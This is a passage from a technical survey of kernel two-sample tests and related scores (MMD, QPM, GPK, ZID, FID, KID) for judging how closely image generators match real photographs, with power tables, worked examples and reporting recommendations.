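| AutoML | 78.4 | 11.4 | 9.1 | 16.1 | 26.8 |
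| Classifier score | 43.3 | 8.0 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 14.2 |
| Classifier accuracy | 40.1 | 6.9 | 5.7 | 8.1 | 12.6 |
| FID (lower is better) | – | 6.48 | 7.38 | 7.48 | 6.29 |

MMDAgg's power on CIFAR-10.1 was 86% with 2,021 images per set, whereas Santoro and Panaretos report 29% with 1,000. By the normal approximation, the larger sample alone would raise the power from 29% to about 71%. Different collections of kernels may account for the rest of the gap.

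The deep kernel almost always detected DCGAN's digits with 400 images, but it detected ScoreSDE's images in only 9% of tests. Even the best test missed ScoreSDE's images about two thirds of the time.

Every test rejected StyleGAN-XL more often than ScoreSDE, although StyleGAN-XL had the lowest FID. The gap in rejection rates is clearest for AutoML, at nearly five standard errors, but is smaller than its standard error for MMD-FUSE and the zero-flow test trained on the ratio. The difference in FID is also small, so the results support the conclusion that FID misses something more strongly than the conclusion that StyleGAN-XL is the worse generator.

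The easiest generator to detect also depended on the test. The three classifier tests rejected the null hypothesis most often for StyleGAN-XL, while the other five did so most often for MeanFlow. MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE did especially well on MeanFlow, perhaps because standard kernels can detect its kind of faults and both tests could use every image.

All of these tests are much weaker than the tests on Inception features in Radzikowski and Modrzejewski's study, which detected a diffusion model's CIFAR-10 images in every run with 780 images from each set. The generators and image processing differed, but Inception had also already been trained on photographs, while the networks here had only 500 images from each set to learn from.

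### The cost of splitting and training

With a fixed kernel and a small difference, halving the number of test images halves the signal-to-noise ratio. This would cut the estimated power of McCarty's face test from 0.27 to about 0.13. A trained kernel must therefore double the signal-to-noise ratio just to make up for the half of the images used to train it.

Extra generated images can make up part of the loss. When P and Q are close, the chance variation in the MMD² estimate is proportional to 1/n + 1/m for n photographs and m generated images. Testing 500 photographs against a very large number of generated images therefore gives about the same variation as testing 1,000 of each. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) shows that using all the available images increases power even when one set is much larger. It compares CIFAR-10, which has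 60,000 images, with CIFAR-10.1, which has 2,031.

Training on too few images can also produce a poor kernel. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* notes that the power ratio is then estimated poorly and the kernel overfits. Liu and colleagues derive a rule for dividing N images between training and testing. The number used for training grows roughly as N^(3/4), so the share used for training should shrink as N grows, but the rule does not give the exact share for a given N.

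Results also depend on the network. Wang and colleagues compared ImageNet with a newer version of its test set, replacing the original networks in the deep-kernel and classifier tests with a much smaller design. The deep kernel's power fell from 11.4% to 7.0%, while the classifier-score test's power rose from 6.2% to 12.5%. Their own ratio-trained test reached 63.5% with 5,763 network parameters. However, they chose its training settings using additional validation images and kept the original settings for the deep kernel and the classifiers, so better tuning may explain part of its lead.

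### Differences that no viewer would notice

A trained kernel can find any consistent difference between two sets of image files, including differences that do not matter. Suppose a generator produces pixel values between 0 and 1 with many decimal places, while the photographs contain only multiples of 1/255. A network could separate the two sets perfectly by checking for those multiples. Rounding the generated values to those multiples would typically move an image the size of an MNIST digit by about 0.03 in pixel space, compared with a median distance of about 10 between digits. No viewer would notice this change, and the value of a Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth would hardly change.

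Compression and resizing can cause the same problem. JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and can leave faint traces at their edges. If only the photographs have been compressed this way, a trained test may reject because of these traces rather than because of errors in the generated images. Two resizing programs can also blur images differently.

Applying the same processing to both sets removes some of these differences. Wang and colleagues resized and normalized the real and generated CIFAR-10 images in the same way, but this cannot always erase traces of earlier processing. A tester can check for such traces by comparing untouched photographs with other photographs compressed or resized like the generated images. If the test also rejects in this comparison, processing may be the reason it rejects the generated images.

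Removing artefacts can also remove real faults. When Sutherland and colleagues rounded every pixel of the GAN's digits to black or white, they removed the trivial differences along with any mistakes the GAN had made in the grey edges of its strokes.

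## Other statistics computed from the same kernel values

The MMD combines three averages of the kernel values into one number, A + B − 2C. Other statistics computed from the same values can detect differences that barely affect that number, such as small differences spread over many directions or a loss of variety in one of the sets.

### The quantum probability metric

The QPM starts from the square root of the kernel, r(x, y) = √k(x, y). If r is itself a kernel, it has a feature map ψ, and ψ(x) has length 1 for every image. Let ψ(x)ψ(x)ᵀ be the table of products of all pairs of these features. Averaging this table over each distribution and subtracting gives the kernel difference operator,

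D = E ψ(x)ψ(x)ᵀ − E ψ(y)ψ(y)ᵀ.

Like a covariance table, D has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, and an eigenvalue λᵢ for each. A positive eigenvalue means that the real images have more weight in that direction, and a negative one that the generated images do. The eigenvalues always add up to zero. In terms of them,

MMD = √(Σ λᵢ²)

QPM = ½ Σ |λᵢ|.

The formula for the MMD holds because the inner product of the tables for x and y is r(x, y)², which equals k(x, y). Castellanos, Korba and colleagues introduced the same distance, without the factor ½, in *Kernel Trace Distance* (2025), two months before McCarty.

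The MMD's witness function weights each direction in proportion to its eigenvalue, whereas the QPM's gives each direction a weight of +1 or −1, however small the eigenvalue.

To compute the QPM from n real and m generated images, McCarty gives this recipe:

1. Compute √k for every pair of pooled images, including each image with itself, and put the values in a matrix G. For a Gaussian kernel, this is the same as multiplying the bandwidth by √2, which turns the 40 of the face experiment into about 57.
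2. Factor G into HHᵀ, for example by Cholesky factorization, a standard matrix routine.
3. Make a diagonal matrix C with 1/n for each real image and −1/m for each generated one.
4. Find the eigenvalues of HᵀCH, which are the eigenvalues of D.
5. Add up their absolute values and halve the sum.

Rounding errors can make step 2 fail when two images are nearly identical, as many MNIST digits are. McCarty avoided this by adding 0.0001 to each diagonal entry of G.

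The four points from the introductory example show how the two distances compare.

| Division | Eigenvalues | MMD | QPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {2, 3} | ±0.761, ±0.045 | 1.078 | 0.806 |
| {0, 3} and {1, 2} | 0.357, 0.269, −0.020, −0.606 | 0.753 | 0.626 |
| {0, 2} and {1, 3} | ±0.313, ±0.110 | 0.469 | 0.423 |

Both rank the divisions in the same order, so they give the same p-value here.

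The main drawback is computing time. The time needed to compute the eigenvalues grows with the cube of the number of images, and every shuffle changes C, so the eigenvalues have to be computed again. A modern processor needs roughly a second for 2,000 images, so a test with 1,000 shuffles takes about a quarter of an hour. With 20,000 images on each side, a single shuffle would take hours.

### Equal MMD, unequal QPM

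Suppose a kernel gives similarity 1 to two images of the same kind and 0 to images of different kinds. D then has one eigenvalue for each kind, equal to that kind's share of the real images minus its share of the generated ones.

One generator produces one kind of image 10 percentage points too often and another kind 10 points too rarely, but is otherwise perfect. A second generator is compared with photographs that are spread evenly over 100 kinds, and its output is spread evenly over 100 other kinds.

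| Generator | Eigenvalues | MMD | QPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds in the wrong proportion | one pair of ±0.1 | 0.141 | 0.1 |
| No kind in common with the photographs | 100 pairs of ±0.01 | 0.141 | 1.0 |

The MMD is the same for a modest fault and for complete failure. In this example the QPM equals the total variation distance, which it never exceeds.

Castellanos and colleagues trace the problem to the similarities within each set of images. Even if two distributions have nothing in common, their MMD cannot exceed √(A + B), where A and B are the average similarities within each. This limit is low when the images are varied or the bandwidth is narrow. The QPM can reach 1 however varied the images are.

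The formulas may also explain why McCarty's QPM generator drew clearer faces. When training minimizes the MMD, the benefit of reducing an eigenvalue is proportional to its size, so the small ones have little influence on the generator. Under the QPM, every eigenvalue has the same influence. Castellanos and colleagues ran a small simulation that moved 100 points towards 100 target points. Some points stayed far from the target when they minimized the MMD, but not when they minimized their own distance.

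### Chance differences also add up

A larger distance does not by itself make a test more powerful, because the distances between shuffled sets may be larger too. If 1,000 photographs and 1,000 generated images are spread evenly over the same 200 kinds, chance alone gives a biased MMD of about 0.045 and a QPM of about 0.25. The chance part of the QPM can also shrink more slowly than that of the MMD as the sample grows. If the eigenvalues of a distribution's average table fall as 1/i², the bound Castellanos and colleagues prove for the QPM shrinks as n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for the MMD. With 16 times as many images, the QPM bound would fall to a half and the MMD bound to a quarter.

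A simplified calculation shows when the QPM should give a more powerful test. It treats the directions as fixed and assumes that, in each of 100 directions, the eigenvalue has a chance standard deviation of 0.002 and the difference between the distributions shifts it by 0.002. It also includes one noisy direction, such as overall brightness, where the distributions do not differ but the chance standard deviation is 0.02. The table shows how far the difference raises each statistic, in standard deviations of its chance variation.

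| Directions | Sum of squares (MMD²) | Sum of absolute values (QPM) | Squares after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 equal directions | 7.1 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| The same, plus one noisy direction | 0.7 | 4.3 | 7.0 |

The MMD does slightly better than the QPM when all directions are equally noisy, even though the difference between the distributions is spread over 100 of them. The QPM does better when a few noisy directions dominate the sum of squares. Pixel space has such directions, including those of lighting and background.

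In the last column, each eigenvalue is divided by its chance standard deviation before squaring, which works best here but requires knowing those standard deviations. Hagrass, Sriperumbudur and Li (2022) developed a practical version in *Spectral Regularized Kernel Two-Sample Tests*. Let vᵢ be the variance of the pooled images along direction i in the kernel's feature space, and tᵢ the difference between the two means in that direction, measured in standard deviations. Then

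MMD² = Σ vᵢ tᵢ².

The variances vᵢ tend to zero, so the MMD gives little weight to differences in the later directions. Hagrass and colleagues replace vᵢ with vᵢ/(vᵢ + γ), which is close to 1 whenever vᵢ is well above the small constant γ. They prove that the resulting test is close to the best possible over a broad class of differences, and that the MMD test is not. For example, if the variances fall as 1/i² and the difference is fairly smooth (θ = 1 in their notation), detecting a difference with a tenth of the squared size takes at least 32 times as many images with the MMD test and about 13 times as many with the best possible test.

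Hagrass and colleagues tested the method on MNIST digits reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, with 500 images in each set. One set contained all ten digits, and the other lacked between one and five of them. The new test had more power than MMDAgg, the combined test from the previous section, especially when only the 8s were missing. For normal distributions with different means, however, the energy test, an older test based on distances, had the most power. The new test sets aside some images to estimate the variances. Hagrass and colleagues suggest using a twentieth of the total, which requires much less computation than a full set of eigenvalues. The regularized MMD in Santoro and Panaretos's comparison is also a test of this kind, and *Non-asymptotic two-sample kernel testing with the spectrally truncated normalized MMD* (2026) develops another variant.

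The evidence for the QPM as an image test is much more limited. McCarty's QPM test easily rejected the MMD generator's faces, but training had reduced the MMD of those faces and not their QPM. McCarty compared the QPM only with the MMD, on two image collections, and Castellanos and colleagues used only small simulated problems. Neither study compares the QPM with trained kernels, MMDAgg or a test that rescales the directions, so it is still unclear whether the QPM is worth the extra computation.

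### Changes that cancel in the MMD

The MMD can also miss a difference because it adds the two within-set averages together. Let k̄ be the average similarity over all pairs of different images in the pool. Shuffling does not change k̄, and A and B both average k̄ over all shuffles. With n images in each set, the formula for the unbiased estimate becomes

MMD² estimate = ((2n − 1)/n) · [(A − k̄) + (B − k̄)].

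If the generated images are less varied than the photographs, they are more similar to one another, so B rises above k̄. The photographs are less similar to one another than the average pair in the pool, so A falls below k̄, which largely cancels the rise in B.

In one example, the Gaussian kernel has bandwidth 1 and the average squared distance between photographs is 2. The generated images have the same mean but 10% less variance, so their average squared distance is 1.8 among themselves and 1.9 to the photographs. In high-dimensional data, most squared distances are close to these averages, which gives A = 0.368, B = 0.407 and C = 0.387. The difference B − A is 0.039, but the MMD² is only 0.001. With 5% less variance instead, B − A is about half as large and the MMD² about a quarter as large.

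Song and Chen (2020) demonstrate the effect in *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* with two normal distributions in 50 dimensions and 50 samples from each. When they shifted the mean of one distribution by 0.21 in every dimension, the MMD test had a power of 0.912. When they also increased its variance by 4%, the power fell to 0.886, although the distributions now differed in two ways. With a 10% increase in variance and no shift, the power was 0.071. They explain that samples from the distribution with the larger variance lie far apart and tend to be closer to samples from the other distribution than to each other.

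### A test that keeps both averages

Song and Chen's generalized kernel test uses the sum and the difference of A and B separately. For sets of equal size, let Z_W be A + B minus its average over all shuffles, divided by its standard deviation over the shuffles, and let Z_D be the same for A − B. The test statistic is

GPK = Z_W² + Z_D².

A permutation test on Z_W alone is the same as the MMD test. Z_D adds information that is lost in the sum. Z_W and Z_D are uncorrelated over the permutations.

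Z_D compares the mean of each photograph's average similarity to all the other images in the pool with the same mean for the generated images. Similarities between the two sets contribute equally to both means, so the difference between the means is a constant times A − B. Less varied images lie closer to the centre of the pool, so their averages are higher. Computing this from an existing table of kernel values takes almost no extra time. McCarty does not report A and B separately for the faces, so it is unclear whether cancellation contributed to the MMD test's result.

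For normal distributions in 50 dimensions that differed only in variance, GPK had a power of 0.472 and the MMD had 0.065. For a difference in means, the MMD did better, with 0.651 against 0.567, because Z_D then adds only noise. Song and Chen report a much larger advantage for GPK in 1,000 dimensions, but part of it comes from how they set the MMD's threshold. They used a bootstrap, and in 1,000 dimensions the resulting test almost never rejected a true null hypothesis. A permutation test would have kept the false rejection rate near 0.05.

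The same paper also compares daily maps from January and February 2015 of where taxi trips from New York's JFK airport ended. Each map is a 30 × 30 grid of counts. With the median bandwidth, A − C was −0.061 for one month and B − C was 0.070 for the other. These nearly cancel when added, so the MMD² estimate was only 0.009. The p-value was 0.141 for the MMD and 0.031 for GPK.

Song and Chen also derive faster versions that replace the shuffles with normal approximations. These versions took about 0.1 seconds for 1,000 samples in each set, compared with 252 seconds for the bootstrap. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) reports similar results for another fast test, which is as powerful as existing tests for differences in means and more powerful for differences in variance.

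More dimensions can make a loss of variety easier to detect. Chen compared 100 samples from a normal distribution with 100 from a contracted version. In 2,048 dimensions, GPK had a power of 0.98 for a contraction of 1%, while KID's power stayed below 0.20 for much larger contractions. If the features vary independently, each one adds information to a sample's distance from the centre, so this distance measures spread more precisely as features are added.

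The MMD can also detect such changes with larger samples, as it did with Radzikowski and Modrzejewski's 10% contraction. GPK's advantage is therefore greatest when the sample or the contraction is small.

### ZID and its power

Chen combines several such statistics in a score called ZID. It computes Z_W and Z_D in three ways: with a Gaussian kernel at the median bandwidth, with another at 0.175 times the median, and with a graph that links each image to its nearest neighbours and weights the links by rank. It converts each of the six values into a two-sided tail probability, as if the value were normally distributed. With these probabilities in increasing order, r₁ to r₆, the score is

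ZID = −log( smallest of 6rᵢ/i, capped at 1 ).

One extreme value is enough to make the combined score high, and no other value can cancel it. As with MMD-FUSE, an ordinary permutation test on this score keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level.

Chen measured power on two sets of 200 CIFAR-10 photographs, one of them altered in a known way, using 128 principal components of their Inception features. The next table gives the power at level 0.05 in 300 runs for the full score and for versions that use only the three Z_W values or only the three Z_D values. The last column comes from separate runs with twelve other methods and lists the best of them where it beat ZID.

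| Difference | ZID | Z_W only | Z_D only | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted mean | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.06 | KID, 0.89 |
| Changed spread | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.84 | PERMDISP, 0.87 |
| Linear dependence | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.13 | FID, 0.87 |
| Nonlinear dependence | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.47 | – |
| Skewness | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.41 | – |
| Kurtosis | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.79 | – |
| Separate clusters, same mean and covariance | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.13 | – |
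| Noise where real features vary little | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.91 | Density, 0.93 |

PERMDISP compares the average distance of each set's images from their own centre, and Density is a score based on nearest neighbours. Each of these methods is good at detecting the kind of difference it measures but poor at detecting some others. FID, KID and the Gaussian MMD each had a power of 0.08 or less for at least one of the eight differences, while ZID had a power of at least 0.70 for all eight. The Z_W values, which correspond to the MMD, barely reflected the change in spread, as expected from the cancellation.

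Chen chose the size of each difference so that the best method would detect it often but not always. Readers can therefore use the numbers to compare methods within a row, but not to judge which differences are hardest to detect. The numbers also do not show how common each difference is among real generators.

In another experiment with the same number of images, ZID detected the 5% contraction that FID and KID missed, with a power of 0.97. When Chen added random noise to the features, ZID's power was 0.68, compared with 0.07 for both FID and KID, but Density reached 0.86. KID was better at detecting a shift along the main direction of variation, with a power of 0.97 compared with ZID's 0.91. When two of the ten image classes were missing, ZID's power was 0.85, slightly below that of FID and KID.

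Chen also checked how often each score ranked a severe difference above a mild one. For the four kinds of difference that leave the mean and covariance unchanged, FID did so in 45 to 55 of 100 comparisons, KID in 48 to 61, and ZID in 83 to 100.

The sign of Z_D shows which set is more varied, which a distance cannot do. Chen used this on DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model with a guidance setting that makes images fit the requested class more closely but vary less. Chen compared 500 generated images with 500 photographs in each of six ImageNet classes. The generated images were more varied than the photographs in all six classes at the weakest guidance, and less varied at the three stronger settings. FID and KID were lowest on average at the second-weakest setting and rose on both sides of it, so a higher value did not show whether the images were too varied or not varied enough. The sign of Z_D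 is not always clear, since the two Gaussian kernels gave opposite signs on the noise images that scored better than photographs on FID.

For real generators, Z_D may be more useful for diagnosis than for detection. With 450 images from BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet, the combined score was 329 for the Z_W values and 42 for the Z_D values. Both scores were far beyond chance, so a test based on Z_W alone would also have detected the difference.

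## What a p-value or a score says about a generator

Evaluations of image generators often merge three questions: whether the generated and real images come from different distributions, how large the difference is, and whether a viewer would care. A p-value helps answer only the first question. The MMD and FID estimate the size of the difference, each on its own scale, and only viewers can judge whether it matters to them.

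An experiment by Chen shows that a p-value can be a poor measure of how much generated images differ from real ones. A diffusion model produced CIFAR-10 images in 5, 15 or 25 steps, and more steps generally give better images. Chen used ZID with 499 shuffles to test 200 images from each setting against 200 photographs.

| Images compared with photographs | p-value | KID | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.002 | 0.0789 | 173.6 |
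| 15 steps | 0.002 | 0.0223 | 138.3 |
| 25 steps | 0.002 | 0.0148 | 130.8 |
| Other photographs | 0.878 | 0.0004 | 121.0 |

KID falls by about 80% between 5 and 25 steps, while the p-value stays at 1/500, the smallest that 499 shuffles can give.

### One small difference at three sample sizes

No generator reproduces the distribution of photographs exactly, so a consistent test will reject every generator once the samples are large enough. In *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, Liu and Gandy (2026) call this well known and give it as one reason ordinary tests cannot show that a model is good enough.

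Suppose photographs fall evenly into 20 kinds, and a kernel gives similarity 1 to two images of the same kind and 0 to all other pairs. A generator makes flawless images, but it produces one kind 6% of the time instead of 5%, and another kind 4%. The MMD is √(0.01² + 0.01²), or about 0.014. The table shows the test's power at level 0.05, and the p-value when the estimated MMD² equals the true one.

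| Images on each side | True MMD | Power | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.79 | 0.004 |
| 50,000 | 0.014 | above 0.999 | below 10⁻¹⁰ |

The generator is the same in every row, but it would usually pass the test with 1,000 images and almost certainly fail with 50,000. The total variation distance is 0.01, so even an ideal judge who saw one image at a time would correctly tell whether it was real or generated only 50.5% of the time.

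### What a failure to reject can support

A failure to reject is informative when the tester knows the test's power against a named difference. The constructed changes of Radzikowski and Modrzejewski measure this. With 780 images on each side, their median-bandwidth test detected the 10% contraction in every run but rarely detected the rotation. If this test failed to reject a generator, a contraction of that size would be unlikely, but a rotation would remain quite possible. (Even 20 rejections in 20 runs show only that the power is above 0.86, with 95% confidence.)

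An equivalence test goes further by reversing the hypotheses. In Liu and Gandy's version, the null hypothesis is that the MMD is at least θ, a margin chosen in advance, so a rejection is evidence that the distributions are close. The procedure is:

1. Compute the biased estimate of the MMD between the real and generated images.
2. Draw a new set of the same size from the real images, with replacement, and compute its MMD from the original set. Do the same with the generated images, and add the two distances.
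3. Repeat step 2 many times, and let η be the value that 95% of the sums do not exceed.
4. Declare the distributions equivalent if the estimate from step 1 is below θ − η.

This works because the MMD obeys the triangle inequality, so the estimate can fall below the true MMD by at most the sum of two sampling errors, one for each set. Step 2 simulates these errors, so if the true MMD is θ or more, the test declares equivalence at most about 5% of the time in large samples.

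The drawback is a wide margin. With McCarty's face kernel and 1,000 images on each side, each sampling error is about 0.03, so η is about 0.06. Even a perfect generator would have an estimate of about 0.04, so the margin θ would have to be above 0.10. For comparison, the MMD between two completely different distributions with this much variety could not exceed about 0.52. With 20,000 images on each side, a margin slightly above 0.02 would be enough.

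Choosing the margin θ is also difficult because the MMD has no natural unit. In an earlier example, the MMD was 0.141 both for a generator that produced two kinds of image in slightly wrong proportions and for one that produced no kind found in the photographs. Both would pass with any margin above 0.141. Liu and Gandy suggest using the smallest margin at which a perfect generator would pass with a chosen probability, such as 80%. This margin depends on how many images the tester has, which may have little to do with how large a difference a user can tolerate.

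An experiment on MNIST tested the method by comparing the digit 1 with mixtures of 1s and 3s. A variant based on a normal approximation declared equivalence too often when the MMD was at or above the margin. The resampling version controlled its error rate and declared identical distributions equivalent nearly every time, well above the 80% target.

### Which of two generators is closer

Developers more often want to know which of two generators is better. Two separate p-values cannot tell them, since both may be as low as the number of shuffles allows. Bounliphone, Belilovsky and colleagues (2015), in *A Test of Relative Similarity For Model Selection in Generative Models*, test the difference between two MMDs directly:

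1. Take a set of real images that neither generator trained on, and a set of images from each generator.
2. Choose one kernel for both comparisons. For a Gaussian kernel, they find the median distance between the real images and each generator's images, and average the two medians.
3. Compute D₁ and D₂, the unbiased estimates of MMD² between the real images and each generator's images.
4. From the same kernel values, estimate the variances V₁ and V₂ of these two numbers, and their covariance C.
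5. Compute p = Φ( −(D₁ − D₂) / √(V₁ + V₂ − 2C) ).

The null hypothesis is that the first generator is at least as close to the real images as the second is. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the second is closer. Shuffling the images would not give a valid p-value here, because all three distributions may differ under this null hypothesis, in which case their images are not exchangeable.

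The covariance matters because both distances use the same photographs. An unusual set tends to raise or lower both estimates together, and much of this error cancels in the difference. Suppose D₁ = 0.013 and D₂ = 0.011, each with a standard deviation of 0.001, and their correlation is 0.6. Then p is 0.013, but it would be 0.079 without the covariance term. Splitting the photographs into two halves, one for each generator, would remove the correlation, but Bounliphone and colleagues found that this gave a weaker test. A follow-up, *Fast Non-Parametric Tests of Relative Dependency and Similarity* (2016), derives the unbiased estimate with the lowest variance for the same problem.

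The formula assumes that both generators differ from the real distribution. If one were perfect, the main part of its variance would vanish and the normal approximation would fail. The approximation probably also becomes less accurate as generators get closer to perfect, for the same reason as in the two-sample test.

Bounliphone and colleagues trained 48 GMMNs with autoencoders on MNIST and compared pairs that differed in design, with 5,000 held-out digits as the reference. Only 65 of 2,240 tests were inconclusive. Networks with few generator layers won 393 of 512 comparisons with deeper ones and also had a much higher average likelihood. The two measures disagreed on autoencoder depth. Shallower autoencoders won 324 of 576 comparisons, but deeper ones had a higher average likelihood, though by much less than its margin of error.

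### Why rankings change

A significant result from this test means one generator is closer to the real data under the chosen kernel and features. A different kernel or set of features can reverse the order, as a narrower bandwidth did for the music generators MusicGen and Stable Audio on VGGish features. With PANNs features, Stable Audio was closer in all 20 comparisons at the median bandwidth, but each generator was closer in 10 at the narrower bandwidth. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski note that their data do not show which order is correct.

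Changing the image features can have the same effect. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) compares two recent generators, Drifting-L and iMF-XL/2. Drifting-L has the better FID, 1.24 against 1.48, but a much worse Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features, 213 against 139. The paper concludes that small differences in FID no longer reliably indicate progress. It also reports pairs of generators with nearly equal FIDs but clearly different Chamfer distances, which are based on the distance from each point in one set to its nearest neighbour in the other. The paper recommends Chamfer distance as an alternative, so its comparisons are not neutral evidence that this distance ranks generators correctly. This caveat does not affect the disagreement between the two Fréchet distances.

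Sample size affects FID, KID and ZID differently. FID has a bias that depends on the number of images, which is why two sets of 200 photographs had an FID of 121. The average KID does not depend on the number of images. ZID measures a difference relative to chance variation, so it tends to grow with the sample even if the generator doesn't change. Chen therefore compares ZID scores only when the sample size, features, reference images and preprocessing are the same.

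Dividing a distance by its chance standard deviation does not make it comparable between data sets. When Radzikowski and Modrzejewski removed the near-duplicates from a collection of folk tunes, about 3% of it, the standard deviation at narrow bandwidths changed by a factor of up to 58. Every score expressed in those units changed by the same factor, while the power of the permutation test barely changed.

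### What to report

Radzikowski and Modrzejewski propose a reporting protocol with a separate measurement for each question.

| Question | Measurement | What to disclose | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the distributions differ? | A two-sample test chosen in advance, such as MMDAgg | Kernels, preprocessing, samples per side, calibration, p-value | Non-rejection does not show equality, and rejection does not measure quality |
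| Do the averages differ? | Distance between the average features | Scaling and uncertainty | Says nothing about spread |
| Do the covariances differ? | The covariance part of FID, or a scaled difference between the covariance tables | Estimation method and uncertainty | Hard to estimate with fewer samples than features |
| Does the variety differ? | Effective number of directions, and the number that hold 90% of the variance | Equal sample sizes and the reference set | Misses rotations and many missing kinds of image |
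| Did the generator copy? | A dedicated test against training data and held-out data | Both data sets, the statistic, its threshold and calibration | Finding no copies does not prove there are none |

Calibration here means the method used to determine how large the statistic gets by chance, including the number and type of shuffles. They also recommend stating which known changes the kernel detects at the sample size used.

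The choice of reference set can decide the result. One music collection was sorted by genre. When Radzikowski and Modrzejewski used its first half as the reference, every test rejected in all 20 runs, although both halves were real music. Random halves led to only 2 to 5 rejections in 50 runs. According to *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), FID can also depend on how a program shrinks the images, and it can vary between software libraries and even between versions of one library.

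Measuring the spread of a generator's output takes more than one number. One randomness setting in a music generator gave output with 2% more total variance than the training data but 8% fewer effective directions. Someone who checked only the total variance would have thought the output was varied enough.

Copying reference images makes a generator look better on a distance, so copying needs its own test. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski replaced between 1% and 10% of one sample with copies from the reference set, some slightly altered. MMDAgg rejected the null hypothesis in only 5 of 360 runs. With 10% copies, the median-bandwidth distance fell by less than one standard deviation, while a narrow-bandwidth distance fell by six to eight. An evaluator who did not suspect copying would have read the larger drop as an improvement.

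The protocol leaves out viewers, since Radzikowski and Modrzejewski did not study perception. A claim that images look realistic needs separate evidence from people.

### The dispute over single scores

A single automated score is useful in practice because it takes less work than a human study. Although it questions FID, *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* calls automated scores reproducible and often indispensable when a large human study is impractical. If people mistake about half of each generator's images for real, and the true rates for two generators differ by one percentage point, detecting the difference with a power of 0.8 would take about 39,000 independent votes per generator. A developer who compares hundreds of versions during training cannot collect that many votes for each.

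A reproducible score can still be imprecise. *Statistical Inference for Generative Model Comparison* (2025) criticises FID and the inception score for putting computational efficiency ahead of statistical rigour. When a table reports scores without uncertainties, readers cannot tell from it whether the leading generator would still lead on a fresh sample.

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) make a broader case against current metrics in *Position*. They tested six pairs of scores on simple artificial distributions for which the right answer is known. In each pair, one score is meant to measure fidelity, or how realistic the generated data are, and the other diversity, or how much of the real distribution the generated data cover. The fidelity scores each passed between four and nine of the 14 checks on whether a score measured what it should. Every score failed to detect a large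 difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical, probably because the other dimensions outweighed it in most of the distances.

Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of the scores they tested can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms. For one fidelity score, about 0.5 was the best attainable value in 64 dimensions, but the same value indicated bad data in fewer dimensions. They still accept using the scores to rank generators, and advise computing several to see whether the results agree. They also accept that an imperfect metric can be very useful and that a perfect one may not exist. They did not test FID, KID or the MMD, so their conclusion does not cover those scores.

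Human evaluation measures realism directly, and the large study by Stein and colleagues found that FID was a poor substitute for it. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper*, which presents one of the generators in that study, reports substantial improvements in FID but warns that such metrics are not enough. Xu and colleagues, however, describe manual inspection as slow, subjective and possibly misleading. They prefer alternatives such as the MMD, provided its distances are computed in a suitable feature space. Even automated evaluation therefore needs someone to check that the chosen features respond to the faults viewers care about.
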